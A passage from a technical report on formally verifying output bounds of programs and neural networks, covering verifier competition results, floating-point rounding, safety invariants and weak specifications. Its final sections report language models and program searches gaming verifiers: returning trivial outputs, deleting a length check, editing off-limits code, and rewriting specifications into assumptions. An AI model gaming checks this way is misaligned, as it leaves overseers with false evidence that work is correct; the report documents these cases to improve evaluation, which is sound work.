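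Branch and bound avoids the limit by treating x ≥ y and x ≤ y as separate cases. A program avoids it more simply because max is a single operation with an exact interval rule. Clipping is also a single operation in a program, but a network has to build it from two ReLUs, which may lose precision.

### What verifiers can handle now

The 2026 competition had 3,373 instances in its main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It settled 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows some of the tests, with time limits averaged over each.

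| Test | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| One output above or below a given number | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 1.5 minutes | 12 of 12 |
| Database and video-streaming decisions | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 2 minutes | 194 of 194 |
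| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 minutes | 68 of 69 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every property of VGG-16, including some that let only a single pixel change, but timed out on many transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Results also depend on how the instances were selected, because the organisers of several tests removed those that simple methods could solve. The winner settled 38 of 60 properties from the six certified networks, which were chosen to include hard cases.

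The second row is closest to this report's question. Each network has one output and two inputs between −2 and 2, and the property puts a limit on that output. Three other tools also settled all 32 instances with methods designed to give proofs. The power-grid test also checks output bounds, such as whether a generator's power stays between its minimum and maximum.

### Wrong answers in the competition

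Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main track. Agate gave 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that wrote invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, 86 of them in one sentence-classification test. nnenum gave 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each.

Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, settled 3,108 instances without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Generated code can therefore serve as the checker as well as the program under test, though finishing a competition without recorded errors doesn't prove that a checker is sound.

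A false proof counts as wrong only if the organisers know the right answer or another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. The test's designers had already removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. A tool that always answered "proved" might also have received full marks, so ACT's result is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

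The scoring even rewards some guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a guess gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times in 16. SobolBox runs the network at many sample points and reports a proof if the range of the sampled outputs contains no violation. Its developer states that these proofs are unsound. In 2026 it reported 204 proofs and had only 2 wrong answers. A year earlier it had 55 wrong answers, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

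Two tests check whether neural network verifiers give wrong answers. One encodes logic puzzles whose answers the organisers know, and the other hides counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. On the hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT gave 8 wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave 1, its only wrong answer. The organisers eventually want to require a proof that a separate program can check, as Linux does for some eBPF programs. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that rounding can break the guarantee. When the network ran in floating point, it classified some certified images differently from other images within the permitted distance.

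### Few varied operations or many uniform ones

Programs are harder to verify in principle than neural networks. No algorithm can decide output bounds for all programs, but for common kinds of network the problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may take exponentially long. A network has no loops that might run forever, no pointers and no calls to unknown code. Developers of verification tools need good rules for only a few kinds of layer, and they can run those rules on thousands of neurons in parallel.

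In practice, a typical evolved formula is far easier to bound than a neural network. The ten-operation program for 2^x has no branches, while an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs that each act like a branch, giving up to 2^300 combinations of outcomes. Each part of a program also tends to have its own meaning, so an engineer can prove a fact about one function and reuse it elsewhere. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2025), proving network properties in an interactive theorem prover is infeasible because networks are massive and their components have no meaning of their own.

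Program verifiers do badly on neural networks. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading program verifiers on networks and parts of networks written in ordinary C. The 912 tasks ranged from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the tasks and wrong on 3%, and left the rest unsettled. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Their task was harder in one respect, because they had to account for rounding and the C mathematics library.

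Network verifiers have trouble with some common programming features. In the database test, the original system used one network to choose which of several others to run. Most verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the designers trained a single larger network to replace them all. Agate could not process steps in which an input determines the size of a list. Program verifiers deal with a much wider variety of code. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) covers several languages and includes a demonstration category for programs whose parts run at the same time.

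The network tools could still help with some candidate programs. α,β-CROWN accepts general graphs of operations, including trigonometric functions, and the power-grid test contains sines, cosines and squares. A loop-free formula made of sums, products and such functions has the same form. If plain intervals can't prove its bound, linear relaxation with branch and bound is worth trying next. A program that searches an array, as the rolling controllers do, would first need to be translated, much as the controllers' mask was replaced with a single number.

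### Turning a network into a program

Another approach is to train a network, which is easy to improve, and then extract a program from it, which is easier to verify. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, extracts a decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the speed is above 3, and ends in a fixed action. VIPER lets the tree control the system, records the states the system reaches, computes the action the network would have taken in each, and fits a new tree to those actions. It gives more weight to states in which a bad choice would do more harm.

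Output bounds for such a tree are almost trivial to find. Every output is one of the fixed values at the ends of the branches, so the smallest and largest of these values are the bounds. Interval analysis can also find exactly which ends are reachable, because each question compares one input with one number, so the inputs that lead to any end form a box.

Bastani and colleagues proved more than output bounds. For a simplified version of the video game Pong, they used Z3 to check whether the tree could ever miss the ball. Z3 found a case where it did. After they made the paddle slightly longer, Z3 proved that the tree never misses.

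Programmatic reinforcement learning, which Verma and colleagues also introduced in 2018, extracts a short program instead of a tree. The user supplies a template for the program, and a search fills it in by imitating the network. On a car-racing simulator, the programs steered more smoothly than the networks and did better on new tracks, but they drove slower laps. With either method, the guarantee applies only to the extracted tree or program, not to the original network.

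Bounds on a program's output can also bound a network's output if a verifier proves that the two stay close. One competition test uses several linear formulas to approximate a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, each for a different region of the inputs. The verifier must prove that the network's output stays within a fixed margin of the formula throughout the region. If a formula gives between −3 and 3 and the margin is 0.5, the network's output lies between −3.5 and 3.5. The network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs. Of the 60 properties in the test, 59 were true, and eight tools that aim for sound proofs proved or disproved all 60.

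Anderson, Verma, Dillig and Chaudhuri combined networks and programs during learning in 2020. Their controller has a network, a simple symbolic policy made of linear pieces, and a set of safe states that the symbolic policy provably never leaves. Before each action, a worst-case model of the system predicts where the network's choice could lead. If every possible next state is in the safe set, the controller uses the network's action, and otherwise it uses the symbolic policy's. Learning repeats three steps:

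1. Training improves the network while the symbolic policy guards it.
2. A new symbolic policy learns to imitate the combined controller.
3. A verifier proves that the new symbolic policy is safe and computes its safe set.

The verifier never has to analyse the network, which avoids the main difficulty described in this section. Unlike a fixed backup controller, the symbolic policy also improves during learning, so the restrictions on the network can loosen. In the experiments, the controllers never broke the safety rules during training.

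That guarantee requires a worst-case model of the system before learning starts. In 2023, Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig removed this requirement with SPICE, which learns the model from experience and uses it to identify safe actions. SPICE had fewer safety violations than existing methods with comparable performance, but it did not eliminate them, because the learned model can be wrong.

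## Does a proof about a program hold on the machine that runs it?

Most of the proofs in earlier sections, including those by Z3 and Dafny, treat numbers as exact. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits and round almost every result to fit, so a program can return a value the proof ruled out.

### How computer arithmetic differs from exact arithmetic

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a whole number called the significand, and a power of two. Kellison (2025), in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, sets out the standard formats. The significand has 24 binary digits in the 32-bit format (float32) and 53 in the 64-bit format (float64). By default, each basic operation returns the number in the format that is nearest to the exact result:

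computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

Here u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for float32 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ for float64.

A single error of this size rarely matters, but later steps can magnify it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. Just above 2^53, neighbouring float64 numbers are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between two of them and rounds to 2^53. Subtracting 2^53 then gives 0. If the program subtracts first, 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The result therefore depends on the order of operations. It also depends on precision, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in float32 and 1 in float64.

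The error formula applies only within the format's range. A result beyond the largest finite number, about 1.8 × 10^308 in float64, overflows and becomes infinity. Infinity minus infinity is NaN. Results very close to zero can underflow, losing digits or becoming zero.

The expression (x + 1/x) − 1/x shows two of these effects. In exact arithmetic it equals x for every positive x. In float64 with x = 10⁻¹⁰, 1/x is 10¹⁰, adding x leaves it unchanged, and the result is 0. With x = 10⁻³¹⁰, 1/x overflows to infinity and the result is NaN.

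Rounding can also break a property of a function. Manino and colleagues give the example of x/(|x| + 1), which always rises with x in exact arithmetic. In float32 it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because |x| + 1 rounds up. An analyser that evaluated this function only at the two ends of an input interval could therefore miss its largest value. Checking only the ends remains safe for each addition or division, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Manino and colleagues also tested 58 textbook properties of functions such as the exponential and the logarithm on every float32 input, and 16 failed.

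### Bounding the exact value or the returned value

Szász and colleagues call a checker theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the program's value in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if it correctly bounds the number the machine returns.

Interval analysis is theoretically sound on a computer if it uses outward rounding, which moves the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. The interval then contains the exact result. It also contains the machine's result if the machine performs the same operations in the same order and at the same precision.

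For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, outward rounding gives [2^53, 2^53 + 2] for the sum and [0, 2] after the subtraction. The interval [0, 2] contains both the exact answer, 1, and the returned answer, 0. If the analyser subtracts first, it gets [0, 0] and then [1, 1]. That correctly bounds the exact value and would prove the declared bounds [0.5, 1.5], but a machine that adds first returns 0, which is outside them. Exact arithmetic in the analyser would not help, because it also gives [1, 1]. The DPDK verifier that treated unsigned division as signed had a similar flaw, since it analysed different arithmetic from the machine's.

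The declared bounds must also be numbers that the format can store. In float32, 0.1 becomes about 0.1000000015, so a clamp with an upper bound of 0.1 can return a number slightly above 0.1.

### The proofs for AutoNumerics-Zero

Real and colleagues proved output bounds for two different evolved programs, one in exact arithmetic and the other in float32. Both programs approximate 2^x for 0 < x ≤ 1. This range is enough to compute 2^x for any x. For example, 2^3.7 equals 2^3 × 2^0.7, and multiplying by 2^3 only changes the exponent of a floating-point number.

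The exact-arithmetic proof for the ten-operation program begins by showing that no division has a zero denominator. The researchers followed the program from input to output, wrote each denominator as a ratio of polynomials, and found where it is zero:

- The first denominator is x, which is zero only at x = 0, just outside the range.
- The second, x + 5783.533/x, is zero only at the imaginary numbers ±76.05i.
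- The third is zero at four complex numbers, none of them real.

Exact formulas exist for the roots of polynomials of degree four or less, and interval arithmetic can account for rounding errors when evaluating them. The researchers also confirmed the results with a numerical root-finder that works for higher degrees.

The program can still overflow on a machine. In float64, 5783.533/x becomes infinity when x is below about 3 × 10⁻³⁰⁵. The overflow is harmless here because a later step divides 501.1 by infinity and gets 0, so the program correctly returns about 1. A program that subtracted one such infinity from another would return NaN.

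The second step bounds the relative error, E(x), by the halving procedure from the section on interval analysis. On an interval [a, b] with midpoint m, where the slope of E has size at most L,

|E(x)| ≤ |E(m)| + L × (b − a)/2.

For the two-operation program on [0, 1], the error at the midpoint is about −0.025 and interval arithmetic gives L = 1.6, so the first bound is 0.82. This is far above the target of 0.0415, so the procedure halves the interval.

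The proved error is 4 × 10⁻⁷ with six operations and 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with ten. The ten-operation program is more than a million times as accurate as earlier formulas of the same length. In exact arithmetic, its output lies between 1 − 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2 + 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The proof does not cover rounding. The program ends by squaring a number three times, which multiplies any relative error in that number by about eight. In float64, the worst-case effects of the ten roundings add up to a further error of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, more than a third of the proved error bound. In float32, a single rounding can cause an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, far more than the proof allows.

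### The separate proof for 32-bit arithmetic

In another search, Real and colleagues ran the candidate programs in float32 and scored them on both speed and accuracy. They measured error in units in the last place (ULPs), where one ULP is the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers. Rounding the exact answer to the nearest float32 number gives an error of at most half a ULP, and numerical programmers generally consider an error below one ULP very good.

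No computer can evaluate 2^x exactly for most inputs, so running the program on every input isn't enough by itself. The researchers also needed a reference whose error they could prove. The proof has three parts:

1. A polynomial with terms up to x^20 differs from 2^x by at most 10⁻¹⁶. This follows from a standard theorem about such polynomials.
2. Evaluating the polynomial in an 80-bit format adds a rounding error of at most 10⁻¹⁸. The researchers proved this with Gappa, a tool that bounds the effect of rounding at every step.
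3. The evolved program differs from the computed polynomial by at most 7.8 × 10⁻⁸. The researchers established this by running both on every float32 number in the range.

Between 1 and 2, one ULP is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, so the total error is at most 0.654 ULP. Gappa handled only the reference polynomial. Exhaustive testing covered the rounding in the evolved program and was feasible because the program has a single input.

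The evolved program was also more than three times as fast as the best conventional ones, because the compiler split its operations into two short blocks instead of forming one long block. The compiler sends long blocks through a routine that distributes work among processor cores, which considerably slows such a small function. The search had no information about the compiler and found the effect by measuring speed. On other Intel and AMD processors, the program was still at least 80% faster than the best conventional one.

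A search that measures compiled programs can also exploit differences in rounding. In float32, for example, a ÷ b is more accurate than (1 ÷ b) × a, although they are equal in exact arithmetic. A compiler may change how a program rounds. Some processors can multiply and add in one step that rounds once instead of twice. If a new compiler version used that step, someone would have to repeat the exhaustive check.

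After the search, Real and colleagues proved bounds only for programs that compute 2^x. For the evolved cosine and several other functions, they relied on tests at about a million points.

### When the order or precision is unknown

Szász and colleagues asked whether verifiers that are sound in theory also bound the output of a deployed neural network. They studied the simplest case, adding a list of fixed numbers, because every layer of a network contains such sums.

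Interval analysis with outward rounding provably contains the exact sum. It also contains the machine's result if the analyser adds the numbers in the same order as the machine. But if the machine may add them in any order, then for some lists and some orders of analysis, the interval misses a result the machine could return. The same is true of affine arithmetic. Verifiers that use linear bounds, such as CROWN, have the same weakness because on a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic.

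An analyser could avoid the problem by finding the orders of addition that give the smallest and largest results, but no simple rule for finding them is known. Szász and colleagues showed that adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest result, and they suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard.

This matters because the order often varies. It can depend on the processor, the numerical library, and how many inputs the network handles at once. Parallel hardware may also change the order between runs.

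Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers on networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or the order of additions. All eight detected the change in behaviour in the easiest test of order, but none detected it in the hardest one or in the test of precision. Some passed an intermediate test, which the researchers attribute to luck because the methods don't guarantee it.

These networks were built to expose the problem, so the results don't show how often it affects ordinary ones. In Murray's tests of three normally trained image classifiers, a search at the usual permitted distances found no certified test image for which rounding broke the guarantee. It found failures only at distances of about two millionths or less. When the weights were deliberately chosen to magnify rounding errors, the search found failures for 24, 204 and 370 certified test images in the three networks,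 which remained almost as accurate as before. A search for programs isn't designed to magnify rounding errors, but it can select for rounding effects that improve the score.

### Fixing the arithmetic

The most direct solution is to fix the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rule, then make the analyser follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation is practically sound under these conditions. This should suit many evolved formulas, because ordinary Python arithmetic on single numbers runs in float64 in the order written. A fixed order is harder to arrange for library functions that add long arrays, and enforcing it can slow down parallel hardware.

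Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a multiple of a fixed step. For example, a 16-bit format with eight binary digits after the point covers −128 to about 127.996 in steps of 1/256. Additions are exact unless they overflow, so their order does not matter. Multiplications round by at most half a step, about 0.002.

The designer of a fixed-point system has to choose between range and precision, as *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) explains, and must still rule out overflow. The ten-operation program for 2^x could not run in the 16-bit format, because its first division gives at least 5,783. Fixed-point arithmetic is simpler to analyse than floating-point, because each digit of a sum depends only on the digits in the same position and a carry. Floating-point addition has to align the numbers first,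 which makes it harder to limit the memory that a network verifier needs, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026).

### Adding rounding to the certificate

A checker can also prove a bound in exact arithmetic and then allow separately for rounding. In exact arithmetic, the two-operation program for 2^x never exceeds 2.0414, which is about 0.0086 below its declared upper bound of 2.05. Rounding its two constants and two operations to float32 changes the result by less than 10⁻⁶, so the machine's output also stays within the bound.

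Murray's 2026 method does this for neural networks. It uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how much an output can change per unit of distance between inputs. In exact arithmetic, a classification is safe within distance ε if the score of the chosen class exceeds every other score by more than L × ε. Murray requires a larger lead:

lead − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at the tested input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within distance ε. Both are needed because the measured lead already contains rounding errors, and those errors will differ at the other inputs.

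The method calculates E₁ and E₂ by going through the network layer by layer. For each layer, it checks that no sum can overflow, then bounds how far rounding can move the outputs. For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for underflow. This bound holds whatever order the machine adds the products in, so it removes the problem that Szász and colleagues found. With 3,072 inputs, the factor is about 0.0002 in float32, but about 3.5 in a 16-bit floating-point format, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

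The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the method certified in float32. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 to measure some of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case for all of it.

| Task | Exact arithmetic | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Pictures of clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
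| Particle physics data | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Small photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

Accounting for rounding made little difference for the first two tasks but removed more than half the certificates for the photographs. The method lost no certificates in float64 and certified nothing in the 16-bit format. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input. ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, did much worse in its float32 mode, verifying at most 0.02% of the test images on four of the five image networks in the comparison.

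Murray's certifier handles only fully connected networks with ReLUs. The theory behind it does not cover combined operations, such as a multiply-and-add that rounds only once, or specialised hardware that rounds differently. Murray proved the theory in a proof assistant but did not verify the Python program that applies it.

### Rounding tools for ordinary programs

Several tools bound rounding errors in ordinary programs. VCFloat recognises operations that involve no rounding, such as multiplication by a power of two, and uses this to tighten its bounds, according to *When Double Rounding is Correct* (2026). *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes PRECiSA, which also covers cases where rounding makes a program take a different branch. In float64, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly above 0.3, so the condition 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 is false. Such a small error can change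 the output greatly, as it probably did for the rolling controller that stalled at 5.400015 mm.

These tools depend on an accurate model of rounding. As *Mechanizing Olver's Error Arithmetic* (2025) points out, a model that underestimates errors makes the guarantee unsound, and one that is too cautious makes the bounds too loose to use. Kellison reports that automatic tools tend to overestimate errors, mostly handle programs without loops or branches, and struggle beyond a few hundred operations. Kellison's tool, NumFuzz, analysed a matrix multiplication with more than four million operations, and the tool's running time grows in proportion to the program's length. However, it supports only addition, multiplication, division and square roots.

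A language model's Python code would usually need translation before the main analysis tools could read it. *Floating-Point Usage on GitHub* (2025) lists the tools' input languages. PRECiSA reads the language of a proof assistant, Daisy reads Scala, and Gappa and FPTaylor each have their own language. Frama-C accepts almost all of C but has only limited support for rounding errors. Any translation must preserve the order of operations, or the bound may not apply to the original program.

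### Verifying the code itself

Manino and colleagues verified the code that will run. The usual file format for sharing neural networks does not fix the order of operations, so the same file can give different outputs on different machines. Translating a network into C makes the order explicit.

Translating a neural network into C can change the verdict on a property. The researchers converted 208 false properties from the neural network competition, each with known counterexamples. For two of them, none of the counterexamples broke the property in the C version. The researchers removed both from the benchmark because they no longer knew whether the properties were true or false.

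Program verifiers can't yet do this at a useful scale, as the low scores in the previous section showed. The largest network in those tests was smaller than the smallest one that Murray certified.

Mathematical functions cause a further problem because the C standard does not specify their exact results, which can differ between libraries. Giving the verifiers the source code of particular libraries brought little improvement. The best rolling controller uses one such function, the exponential. A proof that covers its rounding would need an error bound for the library on the mill's computer, and someone would have to recheck the bound if the library changed.

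## What can go wrong when every output is within bounds?

A system can still fail even if a proof also covers rounding and the program it uses never returns a number outside its declared bounds on the real machine for any input in D. The program's inputs can fall outside the ranges the proof assumes, permitted outputs can add up to a dangerous result over time, and the program can stay within its bounds without doing its job.

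### When inputs leave their ranges

The two-operation program for 2^x, 2.12586 / (2.04138 − x), stays between 1 and 2.05 for x in [0, 1], but it returns about 51 at x = 2 and about −36 at x = 2.1. The proof for [0, 1] is still correct, but it doesn't cover these inputs.

A monitor can catch such inputs by comparing each one with its two limits before the program runs, which takes two comparisons per input. It should accept an input only if it is at least the lower limit and at most the upper one. A monitor that rejects inputs below the lower limit or above the upper one lets NaN through, because both comparisons are false for NaN. If the proof also used a relation between inputs, such as a slab being at least as thick as its target, the monitor has to check that relation too.

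When an input is out of range, the system can switch to a fallback or clip the input to its range. Clipping makes the output bound hold for any number a sensor might report, but the output can still be wrong. If x = 2 is clipped to 1, the program for 2^x returns 2.041, which is within bounds but about half the correct answer, 4. The monitor also checks only the sensor's reading, so if a sensor sticks at 1,000 K while the steel is at 1,500 K, every check passes.

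Wide input ranges make exits rare but loosen the computed bounds. On each range below, x(1 − x) has a true maximum of 0.25.

| Input range | Upper bound from plain intervals |
|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.375 |
| [0, 1] | 1 |
| [−1, 2] | 4 |

Narrow input ranges give tighter output bounds, but inputs fall outside them more often. If each of ten inputs independently falls outside its range 0.1% of the time, at least one is out of range in about 1% of decisions. A controller that acts once a second would switch to its fallback about 36 times an hour. One compromise is to prove tight output bounds for ordinary inputs and looser ones for a wider set, and have the monitor apply the bounds that fit the current inputs.

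A monitor can also warn before a value leaves its range. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors that forecast violations by language-model agents. A range monitor could do this by extrapolating. For example, if a temperature of 1,500 K is rising by 10 K per step and the limit is 1,523 K, it will pass the limit in three steps.

A medical example shows how much the choice of ranges can matter. Samplawski and Cobb (2026), in *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation in a Medical Internet of Things*, evolved a program that converts readings from a pulse oximeter, which measures pulse and blood oxygen, into a standard format for medical records. A theorem prover had to verify each candidate program for all readings that fit the device's schema, a formal description of its data. The schema allows oxygen levels from 88% to 100% and pulse rates from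 59 to 82, plus the codes 127 and 255, which probably mean no reading.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover a patient with an oxygen level of 85% or one with a pulse of 90. A monitor that discarded such readings would lose some of the ones doctors most need. The theorem could have covered a wider oxygen range here with no drawback, because the verified program copies the oxygen level unchanged and the output format accepts any number.

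### When permitted outputs add up

Consider a system whose state x changes by the program's output u at every step:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t), with −1 ≤ u(t) ≤ 1.

Even if every output is within bounds, x may move by 100 over 100 steps. If x starts at 0 and must stay between −10 and 10, a program that always returns 1 takes it past the limit at the 11th step. The best rolling controller similarly exceeded the mill's force limit using only permitted actions.

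To prove that a system stays safe however long it runs, engineers look for an inductive invariant. This is a set S of states that meets three conditions:

- S contains every starting state.
- From any state in S, the next state is also in S.
- S contains no unsafe state.

By induction, the system never leaves S. The intervals that an analyser finds for a program's loop are sound for the same reason.

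Take the program that computes −x/2 and clips it to [−1, 1], and let S be [−10, 10]. Plain intervals give [−1, 1] for u and [−11, 11] for the next state, so they fail to prove that S is an invariant. The dependency problem is to blame, because u depends on x. Cutting S into three pieces is enough to complete the proof:

- For x in [−9, 9], u lies in [−1, 1] and the next state in [−10, 10].
- For x in [9, 10], u is −1 and the next state lies in [8, 9].
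- For x in [−10, −9], u is 1 and the next state lies in [−9, −8].

The safety limit is not always an invariant. Suppose that u changes a vehicle's speed v instead, and that the vehicle moves forward by v at each step. Its position p must never exceed 10. At p = 8 and v = 3, the vehicle is within the limit, but its next position is 11 whatever the program does. The invariant has to allow for braking distance. From a whole-number speed v, the vehicle moves another v(v + 1)/2 forward under full braking, so the condition becomes p + v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 10. At speed 3, the vehicle must be at position 4 or less.

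A barrier certificate describes the safe set with a function B. In a simple version, B is at most 0 at every starting state, above 0 at every unsafe state, and never increases from one step to the next. The system can't reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise above 0. For the clipped program, B(x) = x² − 100 works, since the program never moves x further from 0. The requirement that B never increases is an output bound, because the change in B must be at most 0 for every state, so interval analysis or an SMT solver can check it. Finding a suitable B is usually harder.

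Invariants and barrier certificates both require a model of how the environment responds. Suppose an outside push also changes x at every step. If the push is never larger than 1, S is still an invariant, because the program moves x from 10 to 9 and the push can return it to at most 10. If the push is always 1.2 and x starts at 0, x passes 10 at the 43rd step. No program with the same declared bounds could hold x in place against that push, because its largest correction is 1. Tighter output bounds can therefore make the whole system less safe.

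The number of steps a check covers also matters. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), language-model agents construct the properties and environments for a bounded model checker, and the results hold only within explicit bounds. With the push of 1.2, a check of the first 42 steps would find no violation.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama verified a learned Pong controller in closed loop, that is, together with its environment. Their Z3 proof had to account for the ball's movement as well as the decision tree's outputs. Shields also depend on a model, as do the docking certificates of Jain and colleagues, which rely on a model of the spacecraft's motion.

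### Programs that satisfy the bounds and do nothing useful

Any fixed bounds l and u allow a constant program, such as one that always returns (l + u)/2. If the bounds depend on the input, some constant satisfies them if and only if the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound. A user can check this before the search starts. For 2^x on [0, 1], bounds of 2^x ± 0.1 exclude every constant, because the lower bound reaches 1.9 and the upper bound falls to 1.1.

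In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write Dafny programs, with a reward based mainly on the verifier's verdict. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. But the specification for one task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, and the model met it with a program that returned 0 instead of solving the task.

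Tan looked closely at only five tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from such shortcuts. For a second run, Tan used a language model to screen out weak or trivial tasks, which left 1,149 of 2,334. The best reward in that run was 24.7%. The second run also used tasks from more sources and a different output format, so removing the shortcuts may explain only part of the drop.

Weak specifications are common in collections of verification tasks. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a sample of programs that language models had successfully verified. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in a synthetic dataset had conditions that were always true, which made the programs trivial to verify.

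A proof about format can miss lost or wrong data, as it does in the medical translator. The oximeter reports whether each reading is valid and whether a finger is present. The verified program that Samplawski and Cobb print drops both facts, assigns every reading to the same placeholder patient and dates it 1 January 1970. If the device sends the code 127, the medical record shows an oxygen level of 127%. The output format requires a patient and a date, but the device supplies neither, so no program could have filled them in correctly from the device's data. All ten runs of the search ended with essentially the same program.

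### How a search exploits what the evaluator omits

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved programs that save memory in language models. A model stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in a long text, and the program returns a list of the tokens to keep. In the final tests, the program was supposed to discard 88% of the tokens. The model scored 95.7 on the retrieval tasks when nothing was discarded.

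Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6. The researchers found that these programs kept every token. An edit had removed the step that cuts the ranked list to its permitted length, and the evaluator did not check the length. Every position in the list was valid, so the programs would have passed an interval check on the positions. After the researchers restored the step and enforced the length, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. Their best program, from a separate search, scored 84.6.

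The fault reappeared in a longer run, this time in code that the starting program marked as off limits. The search tool gave the language model no information about the markers and did not reject edits outside the permitted region. The faulty program displaced one without the fault that had scored about 91, and the search did not keep the displaced program.

The language model need not have intended to cheat. Deleting one step is an ordinary mistake, and selection then favoured the result. The Vulcan cache programs that under-reported their memory use benefited from a similar unchecked figure.

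If the score depends on a proof, a candidate can also score higher by changing what the verifier has to prove. It could widen the declared output bounds, shrink D or alter the program under analysis. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) used language models to add the annotations a verifier needs to complete a proof. In one example, the model also changed a variable's starting value, so the verifier would have checked a different program. Earlier work failed to catch some of these changes, which inflated its reported success rates.

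In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), models most often cheated by modifying the specification. One model turned all the properties it had to prove into assumptions. The researchers warn that without a filter for such proofs, models cheat more and more as training continues.

In some systems, each candidate program includes its own specification. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) evolves C programs from descriptions in ordinary language. A candidate gets one point if it passes basic checks and another if the verifier proves that its code meets its own specification. The search stops when a candidate has both points, and a candidate could get the second with a specification that every program satisfies. The prompts include instructions to follow the description, but the score does not measure whether the language model does so. The reported verification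 rate of 90.36% is therefore weak evidence that the programs do what the descriptions require.

*SpecRL* (2026) notes that an empty specification can outscore a meaningful one whose proof fails, and gives empty specifications no reward. This excludes conditions that are always true, but a weak condition such as "the result is at least 0" can still pass.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to add properties that an idle program would violate. A progress property, such as requiring every slab to reach its target thickness, would have exposed the rolling controller that stalled. A responsiveness property requires the output to change with the input. For 2^x, the condition f(1) − f(0) ≥ 0.9 rules out every constant program, and the two-operation program satisfies it with a difference of 1.0. But the condition is also satisfied by a program that returns 1 for x up to 0.99 and 2 for larger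 x, so each added property excludes only some bad programs.

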